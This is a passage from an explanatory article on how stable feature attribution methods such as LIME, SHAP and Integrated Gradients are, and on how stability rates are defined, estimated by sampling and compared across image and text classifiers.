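# Robustness of feature attribution methods on image and text classifiers

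## What do feature attributions show, and in what ways can they be unstable?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. The classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label. An attribution method then scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the label. These parts, called *features*, are pixels or patches in an image and words or pieces of words ("tokens") in a text. Developers use the scores to debug models, and researchers have proposed them for medicine and law, where people must decide whether to act on a prediction. In practice, people usually look only at the few features with the highest scores.

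Feature attributions can be fragile in several largely unrelated ways, and researchers use the words "stability" and "robustness" for all of them. Distinguishing these ways requires knowing roughly how the attribution scores are computed.

### What a user sees

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle. A Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of small patches, labels it correctly. LIME, one of the methods described below, scores the patches, and the user sees the highest-scoring ones highlighted. With only those patches visible, the classifier still answers "loggerhead sea turtle", which looks like decent evidence that they account for the prediction. But revealing three more patches changes the answer to "coral reef".

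For text, the display is a sentence with some words highlighted. Jin and colleagues used tweets from TweetEval, a collection of tasks such as detecting irony, hate or sentiment, and versions of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned for those tasks. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the invented tweet "Crew was lovely but we sat on the runway for three hours" negative, and an attribution method ranks "sat", "runway" and "hours" highest. The user concludes that the classifier reacted to the delay. That may well be right, but "lovely" is not highlighted, which will matter later.

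### Gradient-based methods

The oldest of the methods here is gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate with a linear classifier. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight in $w_c$ directly gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

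$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's score is the absolute value of its derivative or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so for text the method uses the derivative with respect to each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token inside the model. This derivative is also a vector, which the method reduces to a single number, such as its length.

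A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot, but a pixel can contribute to the score even when the derivative is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ its derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no importance, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

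Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects derivatives along a whole path instead of at one point. The path is the straight line from a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$. Feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative equals 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds in general: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Software replaces the integral by a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues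 found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000, and completeness offers a convenient check on whether the number was high enough.

The baseline is hard to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text, though they acknowledge that the zero embedding corresponds to no real text. The formula gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, so with a black baseline, a penguin's black pixels get a score of zero for the label "penguin". *IG2* (2024), which presents a later method of the same type, lists several baselines and notes that there is no consensus on which is best.

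Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier before transformers, turns a picture into a stack of small maps, each of which registers where some visual pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, because its maps respond to things like object parts and still keep their place in the image. For each map $A^k$ they average the derivatives of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions, which yields one weight per map. They then add up the weighted maps and keep only the positive part:

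$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values in Grad-CAM because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. For the networks they used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the image. This enlargement produces the soft blobs in a Grad-CAM picture and gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, regardless of what the network does with them individually.

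MFABA, a more recent boundary-based attribution method, also appears in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, on the gradient-based side.

### Perturbation-based methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only needs to run the classifier many times, without derivatives or access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, represent an input as a string of ones, one for each feature, so the tweet about the runway becomes twelve ones. LIME draws a random mask by picking how many words to keep and then which ones. It deletes the other words, runs the classifier on what is left, and records the probability of "negative". After repeating this thousands of times, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the mask. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model.

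Masks that leave the tweet nearly intact count for more in the fit than masks that wreck it. The weight of an altered input $z$ is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original $x$ and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Written out, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

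Here $z'$ is the mask, $f(z)$ the classifier's output on the altered input, and $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ the linear prediction. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short by ruling out any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Searching every possible set of $K$ features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes unimportant coefficients to zero, and then refit their weights. They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it faithfully, however many masks one draws.

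SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. With $F$ for the set of all features and $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

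$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

If the words of the tweet are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of "runway" is the average change in the output when that word appears, taken over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee show that, among attributions that add up the effects of the features, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never drops when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

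Computing the average exactly is feasible for the tweet, which has 4,096 subsets of words. An image cut into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets, so any practical version has to sample. One can draw random orders and average the movements. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME, without the penalty and with a different weight for a mask that keeps $|z'|$ of $M$ features:

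$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

These weights are largest for masks that keep almost all the features or almost none. In the twelve-word tweet, a mask that keeps one word gets 252 times the weight of a mask that keeps six. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses every mask. Using only a sample of masks gives an estimate that varies with which masks are drawn.

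These methods don't all measure the same quantity, so they can't all be ranked by how well they measure it. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number at every point on the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each variable half the credit, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the choice.

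### From scores to an explanation

Turning attribution scores into something a person can look at requires choosing the features, how many to keep, and what to replace any that are removed with.

For images, the features may be single pixels, square patches, or *superpixels*, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. LIME traditionally uses superpixels, around a hundred per image in one common setting. Jin and colleagues divide images of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches. Comparing methods on the same patches requires pooling the pixel scores within each patch, so a single high-scoring pixel may have little effect on the patch's score. The choice is easier for text, where Jin and colleagues treat each token as a feature.

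Another choice is the number of features to keep, $k$. Jin and colleagues keep the top quarter, which is 49 of 196 patches, or three of the twelve words in the tweet. Ribeiro and colleagues show ten superpixels in one image example. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares the 100 highest values out of 150,528, or 0.07% of the map. "The most important features" can therefore mean very different things. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, choose $k$ less arbitrarily. They go down the ranking, adding features until the resulting explanation passes a set of tests, so $k$ differs from input to input.

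Keeping only $k$ features discards information, whatever the value of $k$. The gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped may be tiny. The ranking also depends on how a method treats the sign of the scores. In the runway tweet, "lovely" is strong evidence against the label "negative", so LIME and SHAP would probably give it a large negative score, which puts it at the bottom of a ranking from high to low. Gradient saliency uses absolute values and might well put the same word at the top.

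Removing every feature outside the explanation's selection gives a *masked input*. A classifier generally cannot accept an input with missing features, so they have to be replaced with something. Jin and colleagues multiply them by zero. For text, a special mask token is another option. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out missing superpixels, although Lundberg and Lee describe the same method as filling them with the average of neighbouring pixels. SHAP is defined using the classifier's expected output given only the features that are present, which in practice means filling the gaps with values from other data or with averages. Even the meaning of zero varies, since it is black in raw pixel values but the average colour in a network trained on zero-centred images, such as the one Simonyan and colleagues used.

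The choice of filling matters because it can affect the classifier's prediction. A photograph with three quarters of its area blanked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop for that reason alone. The usual minimum requirement for an explanation is *consistency*, which means that masking everything else should leave the prediction the same as for the full input. Xue and colleagues consider this reasonable for image models, since Vision Transformers can stay accurate with only a fraction of the picture present. It is less obviously reasonable for a tweet, since a masked version such as "Sat runway hours" is not a sentence, and a classifier's prediction on it may show little about how it handles sentences.

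### Four meanings of "stable"

If the highlighted patches are the reason for a prediction, uncovering a little more of the same picture should not change that prediction. The turtle explanation fails this test. Xue and colleagues give a starker example, in which the classifier answers "goldfish" when shown only the top quarter of a goldfish picture according to SHAP, but "axolotl" when one more patch is added. Adding "lovely" to the tweet's explanation could have a similar effect if the classifier calls "sat runway hours" negative but "lovely sat runway hours" positive. The *stability rate* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ more features are restored. Measuring it requires running the attribution method only once, and the rest of the test depends on how the classifier responds to masked inputs. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that keeps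 every feature is trivially stable, so comparisons only make sense between explanations of similar length.

*Input robustness* concerns how much the attribution itself changes when the input is altered slightly. To test it, one can brighten the turtle photograph a little, check that the classifier still predicts "loggerhead sea turtle", compute a new attribution, and compare it with the original, for instance by counting how many top features they share. For the tweet, one might replace "crew" with "staff". Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rightly insist on checking that the prediction is unchanged, because an attribution explains one particular prediction and should be free to change if that prediction does. They use alterations that a camera or a website might cause, such as a 15-degree rotation or heavy JPEG compression. The test itself involves no masking, though the attribution method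 may mask features internally.

*Repeatability* is whether a method gives the same attribution when it runs again on the same input and model. LIME draws new random masks each time, so a first run on the tweet might return "sat", "runway" and "hours" and a second run "but", "runway" and "hours". Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this noise because of the proximity weights, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Gradient saliency has no random step, so it returns the same map every time, apart from rounding differences. With LIME or sampled SHAP, poor repeatability also affects measurements of input robustness, because two runs would give somewhat different attributions even on identical images.

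Finally, attributions can change when a model is retrained. Suppose two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both recognise a turtle, but the saliency map for one highlights the shell and the map for the other highlights the flippers. The networks may rely on different evidence, in which case a good attribution method should report the difference, so it is not clear that anything has gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for networks that give identical outputs on every possible input, and gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients both meet that requirement. It does not cover retrained networks that agree on one photograph but may differ on others.

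Doing well in one of these senses guarantees very little about the others. Gradient saliency is perfectly repeatable, but the derivative can differ greatly between two almost identical images. LIME with too few masks could have the opposite problem. If the turtle fills most of the frame, many different sets of 49 patches may be enough to preserve the prediction when other patches are added, and LIME could return a different one of those sets on every run. A method that always highlights the 49 patches nearest the centre of the image would score perfectly on input robustness, repeatability and retraining without using the classifier at all. Whether its explanations survived the addition of a few patches would depend on where the turtle was in the image.

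## How is a stability rate defined and measured?

The classifier's label for the turtle photograph changed to "coral reef" when three more patches were added to the 49, out of 196, in LIME's explanation. There are 518,665 ways to choose three more patches. The explanation is poor if most of them change the label to "coral reef", but few users would mind if only one does. Jin and colleagues designed the stability rate to distinguish these cases.

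### Hard stability and the stability rate

An explanation can be written as a string $\alpha$ of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature it keeps. Multiplying the input $x$ by this string, feature by feature, gives the masked input $x \odot \alpha$. An *additive perturbation* of $\alpha$ is a string $\alpha'$ that keeps everything in $\alpha$ and switches on at most $r$ further features. All the additive perturbations together form the set

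$$\Delta_r(\alpha) = \{\alpha' \in \{0,1\}^n : \alpha' \ge \alpha,\ |\alpha' - \alpha| \le r\}$$

where $\alpha' \ge \alpha$ means that no feature of the explanation goes missing, and $|\cdot|$ counts the ones. The set includes $\alpha$ itself, because adding nothing counts as an addition.

The explanation is *hard stable* at radius $r$ if

$$f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha) \quad \text{for every } \alpha' \in \Delta_r(\alpha)$$

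where $\cong$ means that the classifier $f$ returns the same label for both. Xue and colleagues introduced this property under the name "incremental stability". They reserved the word "stable" for a stricter condition with no limit on the number of added features. An explanation that meets the stricter condition is also consistent, since adding every hidden feature produces the full input. Hard stability at a small radius carries no such guarantee, and an explanation can hold firmly to a label that the full input does not get.

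The stability rate replaces "every" with a probability:

$$\tau_r(f, x, \alpha) = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

Here each string in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is equally likely. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability, and a lower rate means that at least one addition changes the label.

The rate depends only on whether the predicted label changes. A fall in the classifier's confidence in "turtle" from 99% to 51% doesn't affect it, while a switch between two breeds of terrier counts as much as a switch from turtle to reef. The rate also measures only the effect of adding patches to those the explanation kept, not the effect of removing any of them.

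### An example with six features

Take a toy classifier with six features, whose weights are $a=3$, $b=2$, $c=-3$, $d=-3$, $e=1$ and $g=1$. It adds up the weights of the visible features and returns class A if the total is positive and class B otherwise. The explanation is $\{a, b\}$, which has a total of 5 and therefore gets class A. Four features are hidden, so there are $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ additions of up to two features:

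| Features added | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | A |
| c | 2 | A |
| d | 2 | A |
| e | 6 | A |
| g | 6 | A |
| c and d | −1 | B |
| c and e | 3 | A |
| c and g | 3 | A |
| d and e | 3 | A |
| d and g | 3 | A |
| e and g | 7 | A |

At radius 1, all five additions (including the empty one) keep the class, so the stability rate is 1. At radius 2, adding $c$ and $d$ together flips the class, so the rate is 10/11, or about 0.91. The explanation is therefore hard stable at radius 1 but not at radius 2. Revealing the hidden features one at a time would not expose this flip, because $a$ and $b$ outweigh either $c$ or $d$ alone.

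Radius 3 allows four more additions, two of which ($c$, $d$, $e$ and $c$, $d$, $g$) bring the total to 0 and change the class to B, so the rate drops to 12/15, or 0.80. Radius 4 adds only the full input, whose total of 1 gives class A again, so the rate rises to 13/16, or about 0.81. The stability rate can rise again at a larger radius because it is an average, whereas an explanation that fails hard stability at one radius fails it at every larger one.

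### Estimating the rate from a sample

Eleven additions are easy to check. For an image with 147 hidden patches, the number of masks at radius $r$ is

$$|\Delta_r(\alpha)| = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{147}{i}$$

which comes to 10,879 at radius 2, about 553 million at radius 5 and about $10^{15}$ at radius 10. DebugML, the blog on which Jin and colleagues explain their method, puts the growth at the order of $m^r$ for $m$ hidden features. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would finish radius 2 in 11 seconds, radius 5 in about six days and radius 10 in over 30,000 years, all for one explanation of one photograph.

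Jin and colleagues' Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) samples instead. It draws $N$ masks from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ at random, with replacement, runs the classifier on each masked input, and compares the label with the one for the explanation alone. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th mask gives the same label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the share of ones:

$$\hat\tau_r = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}$$

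The method needs no access to the inside of the classifier and works with any attribution method, because it starts from the finished explanation.

How large $N$ must be follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent random quantities strays from its expected value. Each draw yields a 1 or a 0 and has expected value $\tau_r$, so

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\tau_r - \tau_r| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

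If the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is to be at most $\delta$, it is enough that $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2} \le \delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $\ln 20 / 0.02 = 149.8$, so 150 masks are enough, which is the number Jin and colleagues used. Setting both to 0.05 raises the requirement to 738 masks, mostly because of the smaller error $\varepsilon$. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 requires only 265 masks, whereas lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 while keeping $\delta$ at 0.1 requires 14,979.

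The formula doesn't include the number of features or the radius. Similarly, an opinion poll's precision depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. In DebugML's worked example, the estimate is 0.953, so at an error of 0.1 the guarantee would place the true rate at 0.853 or higher.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for any true rate. At a true rate of 0.5, the hardest case, an estimate from 150 masks has a standard error of 0.041 and is off by more than 0.1 in between 1% and 2% of cases, well below the 10% that the guarantee allows. At a true rate of 0.95, the standard error is only 0.018. However, the guarantee covers only one explanation at one radius. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 extends it to 100 different radii, so that all the estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 90% probability, but this raises the requirement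 to 381 masks per radius.

Short texts often don't need sampling. If an explanation keeps three of a tweet's twelve words, nine are hidden, and there are 46 masks at radius 2 and 512 in total. Checking all 46 takes less computation than drawing 150 at random and gives the exact rate.

### What the test for hard stability guarantees

Jin and colleagues give a separate rule for the case in which all the sampled masks keep the label. Suppose that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the masks in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ would change it. Each draw then keeps the label with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ draws do so with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. That is at most $\delta$ when

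$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With both parameters at 0.1, this gives 22 masks, since $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.098. With both at 0.05, it gives 59. These numbers are smaller than before because the rule only has to exclude a high rate of flips, not estimate the rate.

The name "certifying hard stability" slightly overstates what the 22-mask rule guarantees. Hard stability means that no addition changes the label, while the rule allows up to 10% of additions to change it, which for the image at radius 2 would be more than a thousand masks. In the six-feature example, 22 random draws at radius 2 miss the pair $c$ and $d$ about 12% of the time. When they do, the rule correctly certifies that at most 10% of additions flip the class, but 9.1% still do, so the explanation is not hard stable.

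Jin and colleagues used 150 masks for this test too, which lowers the tolerated share to about 1.5% at the same confidence. This guarantee is much stronger, but if exactly one of the 10,879 masks at radius 2 changes the label, 150 draws still miss it 98.6% of the time. A single label change in the sample proves that the explanation isn't hard stable.

The 90% comes from $\delta$, which limits how often the test passes an explanation that is worse than $\varepsilon$, but not the share of such explanations among those that pass. If nearly every explanation tested is slightly worse than $\varepsilon$, most of the ones that pass will be too.

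Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, where an opponent could search for the one harmful addition rather than draw masks at random. Certificates that cover every addition exist, but they apply to smoothed versions of a classifier.

### What the radius means under uniform sampling

Drawing uniformly from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ makes every mask equally likely, but not every number of added features. Of the 10,879 masks at radius 2, one adds nothing, 147 add one patch and 10,731 add two. The rate for "up to two patches" is therefore almost entirely a rate for exactly two. If every single patch changed the label when added alone but no pair did, the stability rate at radius 2 would still be 0.986.

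To reproduce these proportions, SCA first draws the number of patches to add, $k$, with probability $\binom{147}{k}/|\Delta_r(\alpha)|$, and then picks which $k$ patches to add uniformly at random. The first step uses logarithms because the binomial coefficients reach about $10^{43}$.

At small radii, the number of patches added is nearly always the maximum. This is true of 93% of masks at radius 10 and about half at radius 50. It is true of practically none at radius 100, because there are far more ways to choose about half of the 147 hidden patches than to choose 100 of them. Under uniform sampling at radius 100, the number added averages about 73.5, with a standard deviation of 6, and lies between 62 and 85 about 95% of the time. Raising the limit from 100 to 120 allows more masks, but they are such a tiny fraction of the total that a random draw will almost never select one.

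A plot of the stability rate against the radius must therefore flatten, for any explanation and any classifier. From radius 90 onwards, the curve for a single image can't move by as much as half a percentage point, so a flat stretch at the right of the plot is not evidence that an explanation has withstood 100 or 120 extra patches. Jin and colleagues remark that a perturbation of size 100 affects over half of the features in an image. This is true of the largest addition allowed at that radius, but a typical one reveals about three-eighths of the image.

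Jin and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to fix the number of added features exactly. Writing $\tau_{=k}$ for the probability that the label survives an addition of exactly $k$ features, and $m$ for the number of hidden features, the ordinary rate is a weighted average:

$$\tau_r = \sum_{k=0}^{r} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{|\Delta_r(\alpha)|}\, \tau_{=k}$$

In the six-feature example, the exact-size rates for one, two, three and four added features are 1, 5/6, 1/2 and 1. The dip at three is much clearer than in the ordinary rate, which only falls to 0.80. A more cautious version takes the lowest of the exact-size rates up to $r$, which gives 5/6 at radius 2 and 1/2 from radius 3 on. This version cannot rise as $r$ grows, and in the perverse case above it would be 0 where the ordinary rate is 0.986. However, each size needs its own sample, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to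 be too low. For large radii, the exact-size rate still seems the better choice, since it measures stability when exactly 100 patches are added, for example.

The radius is also hard to compare between images and text. Revealing two features uncovers 1.4% of what is hidden in the image but 22% of what is hidden in the twelve-word tweet. The tweet has only nine hidden words, so its curve stops at a radius of nine. Jin and colleagues extend the curves of shorter texts by repeating the last value. An average over many tweets at a large radius therefore includes repeated values from tweets that ran out of hidden words at a much smaller radius.

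### Comparing two methods over many inputs

DebugML shows LIME and SHAP explanations of the same image that look much alike but have stability rates at radius 2 of 0.37 and 0.76, respectively. If each rate were estimated from 150 masks, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05, so the gap would be far too large for sampling error to explain. Testing whether SHAP is more stable than LIME in general would require many images, and the main source of error would then be variation between images.

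The natural comparison is paired. For each image $i$, one estimates the rate for both methods and takes the difference $d_i = \hat\tau_i^A - \hat\tau_i^B$. The result is the average difference $\bar d$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by the square root of the number of images. Pairing helps because some images are easy for every method. If a turtle fills the whole frame, most explanations will survive a few extra patches, and if it is a speck on a reef, most won't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the gain for two language models that answer the same questions, and the formula carries over to two attribution methods on the same $n$ images:

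$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau^A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau^B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau^A, \hat\tau^B)}{n}$$

An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance term. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to judging two students by different exams, since the one with the higher mark may have had easier questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that pairing typically lowers the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 percentage points to 8.

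Suppose, as an invented example, that two methods are tested on the same 2,000 images, that each method's stability rates have a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, and that the correlation between the methods is 0.8. The 95% interval is then about ±0.011 around each method's average, but only about ±0.007 around the paired difference. If the averages differ by 0.01, the data show a small difference, even though the two methods' intervals overlap heavily and a reader of the plot would probably call it a tie. Jin and colleagues computed 95% intervals where appropriate but do not describe a paired comparison, so overlapping intervals on their plots are weak grounds for concluding that two methods are equally stable.

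They obtained the intervals with 1,000 rounds of the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. A paired version draws 2,000 images at random from the original 2,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the difference between the two methods' rates on each image drawn, averages these differences, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how vision-language models read values from bar charts, resamples paired differences in this way and also reports the share of inputs with a positive difference. That share would be useful for stability rates too, because an average gap of 0.05 could come from a small advantage on nearly every image or a large one on a few. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for the interval when the quantity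 is a plain average over many inputs, because the standard error above is enough.

The error of ±0.1 that SCA allows for each image might look alarming next to differences of a few hundredths. Most of it disappears in the average. The variance of a method's average rate has two parts, one from the choice of images and one from the choice of masks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\tau) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau(1-\tau)]}{N}\right)$$

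Miller works through an applicable case in which the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term in the brackets is then 1/12 and the second is $1/(6N)$, so with 150 masks per image, the second term adds only 1.3% to the variance. With 2,000 images, the choice of images contributes a standard error of about 0.0065, and the choice of masks contributes at most 0.0009.

For estimating only the average, it is therefore better to add images than masks per image. The same 300,000 classifier runs, spread over 30,000 images with ten masks each, would reduce the standard error from 0.0065 to 0.0018. In practice the gain is smaller, because every new image also needs its own attribution, and LIME alone can take thousands of runs per image. Mask sampling matters somewhat more for paired differences, because pairing removes only the variation that the two methods share. In the invented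 example, it could account for up to about an eighth of the remaining variance.

All of these calculations treat the inputs as independent, which can make the intervals too narrow. Miller's example is DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was three times larger once the calculation accounted for the grouping. Jin and colleagues' 10,653 text samples come from six tasks, with RoBERTa fine-tuned separately for each. Intervals based on individual tweets can support a claim about further tweets from those six tasks, but for a claim about text classifiers in general, the number of independent cases is closer to six. The image results cover three models, two of which are ResNets.

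## Which methods have the highest stability rates on images and on text?

LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates on images in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, followed by Integrated Gradients and MFABA, with a random choice of patches last. On tweets, the same methods were hard to tell apart. The image result is probably right, at least for the methods and settings they tried. The text result is harder to interpret because an earlier test with the same language model seems to have separated the methods more clearly on text than on images.

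### Images

Jin and colleagues tested three image classifiers: a Vision Transformer (ViT) and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the smaller ResNet18. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, two from each of its 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they compared the 49-patch explanations from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA with a baseline of 49 random patches.

All four methods beat the baseline on images, but the baseline is easy to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so even the 49 central patches would probably beat a random scatter. The lead of LIME and SHAP over the other two methods is more informative. Jin and colleagues call this lead "sizable" across all radii in an earlier draft of the paper, which used 1,000 images, one per class. Their NeurIPS poster gives the same ordering.

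A lead at all radii is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the stability rate measures slightly different things at small and large radii. At a radius of 2, it measures whether the label stays the same after a small addition to the explanation. At a radius of 100 or more, a typical masked input already shows about five-eighths of the image. If the classifier can usually recognise the object from that much, most of these inputs get the same label as the full image. The stability rate then mainly measures whether the explanation alone also gets that label, which is consistency. LIME and SHAP should do well at this, since both look for patches that raise the probability of the original label when other patches are missing.

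Stability rates also differ greatly between individual explanations, which the averages don't show. In DebugML's example, two similar-looking explanations have rates of 0.37 (LIME) and 0.76 (SHAP) at radius 2. Of the 10,879 possible additions, roughly 6,900 would change the label of LIME's explanation and 2,600 would change the label of SHAP's. These two methods do best on average, so knowing that an explanation came from LIME doesn't help much in judging whether it is stable, and neither does looking at the picture.

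Similar explanations can differ this much if one of them leaves the classifier close to a tie. The draft by Jin and colleagues shows a SHAP explanation of a cardoon, a plant closely related to the artichoke. Adding a little more of the picture changes the label to "artichoke", at 50.19% against 49.74% for "cardoon". This counts as a full failure in the stability rate, although the two scores differ by less than half a percentage point. When the scores are this close, two explanations that differ by a patch or two could easily get different labels.

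The ranking of gradient-based methods also rests on only Integrated Gradients and MFABA. Jin and colleagues did not include gradient saliency or Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM in particular might behave differently, because it selects smooth, connected regions, and a connected piece of a turtle may be easier to recognise than the same number of scattered patches.

The comparison uses only one explanation size. Jin and colleagues varied the size in a small test with ResNet18, using 50 images and random selections of 20 to 120 patches. Larger selections were more stable when 20 or 40 further patches were allowed, though for the ordinary classifier the gains shrank as the selections grew. Stability rates for LIME at 25% and SHAP at 40% are therefore not comparable. The ranking of the methods may also change with size, since a method could be good at finding the ten most important patches but poor at finding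 the next forty. The small test can't show whether the ranking changes, because it used random selections instead of ones chosen by the methods.

The results also depend on the stability measure. Jin and colleagues could not clearly separate the methods, even on images, with the older certificates for hard stability, which hold only for smoothed classifiers and only for a few added patches. This probably reflects how conservative the certificates are, since the turtle and goldfish examples show that real explanations can fail after one to three additions.

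### Tweets

For text, Jin and colleagues used 10,653 items from six TweetEval tasks: predicting a tweet's emoji, emotion and sentiment, and detecting hate speech, irony and offensive language. They left out a seventh task, detecting a tweet's stance on a topic, because fine-tuned models for it were not readily available.

They describe the methods as "less distinguishable" on RoBERTa, and Jin and colleagues call the differences smaller in their poster. Sample size is unlikely to explain this. If stability rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average over 10,653 tweets has a standard error of about 0.003, which is less than half the standard error for the images. A difference as large as the one on images should have been easy to see, at least if it held across the six tasks.

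The four methods might be hard to distinguish on text because they all find the words that decide the prediction, in which case any of them would do, or because none is much better than picking words at random. Jin and colleagues claim a clear lead over the random baseline only for the image models, so the second explanation remains possible.

In a separate experiment on smoothing, the draft by Jin and colleagues plots stability rates for random selections of a quarter of the features, which hint at a baseline. The plot for RoBERTa covers rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, at radii up to 16, and the one for ViT covers roughly 0.3 to 0.6, at radii from 20 to 100. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and the plots include smoothed classifiers. But if a random selection of words already has a stability rate of 0.8, even a perfect method can improve on it by only 0.2.

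### An earlier test with a different pattern

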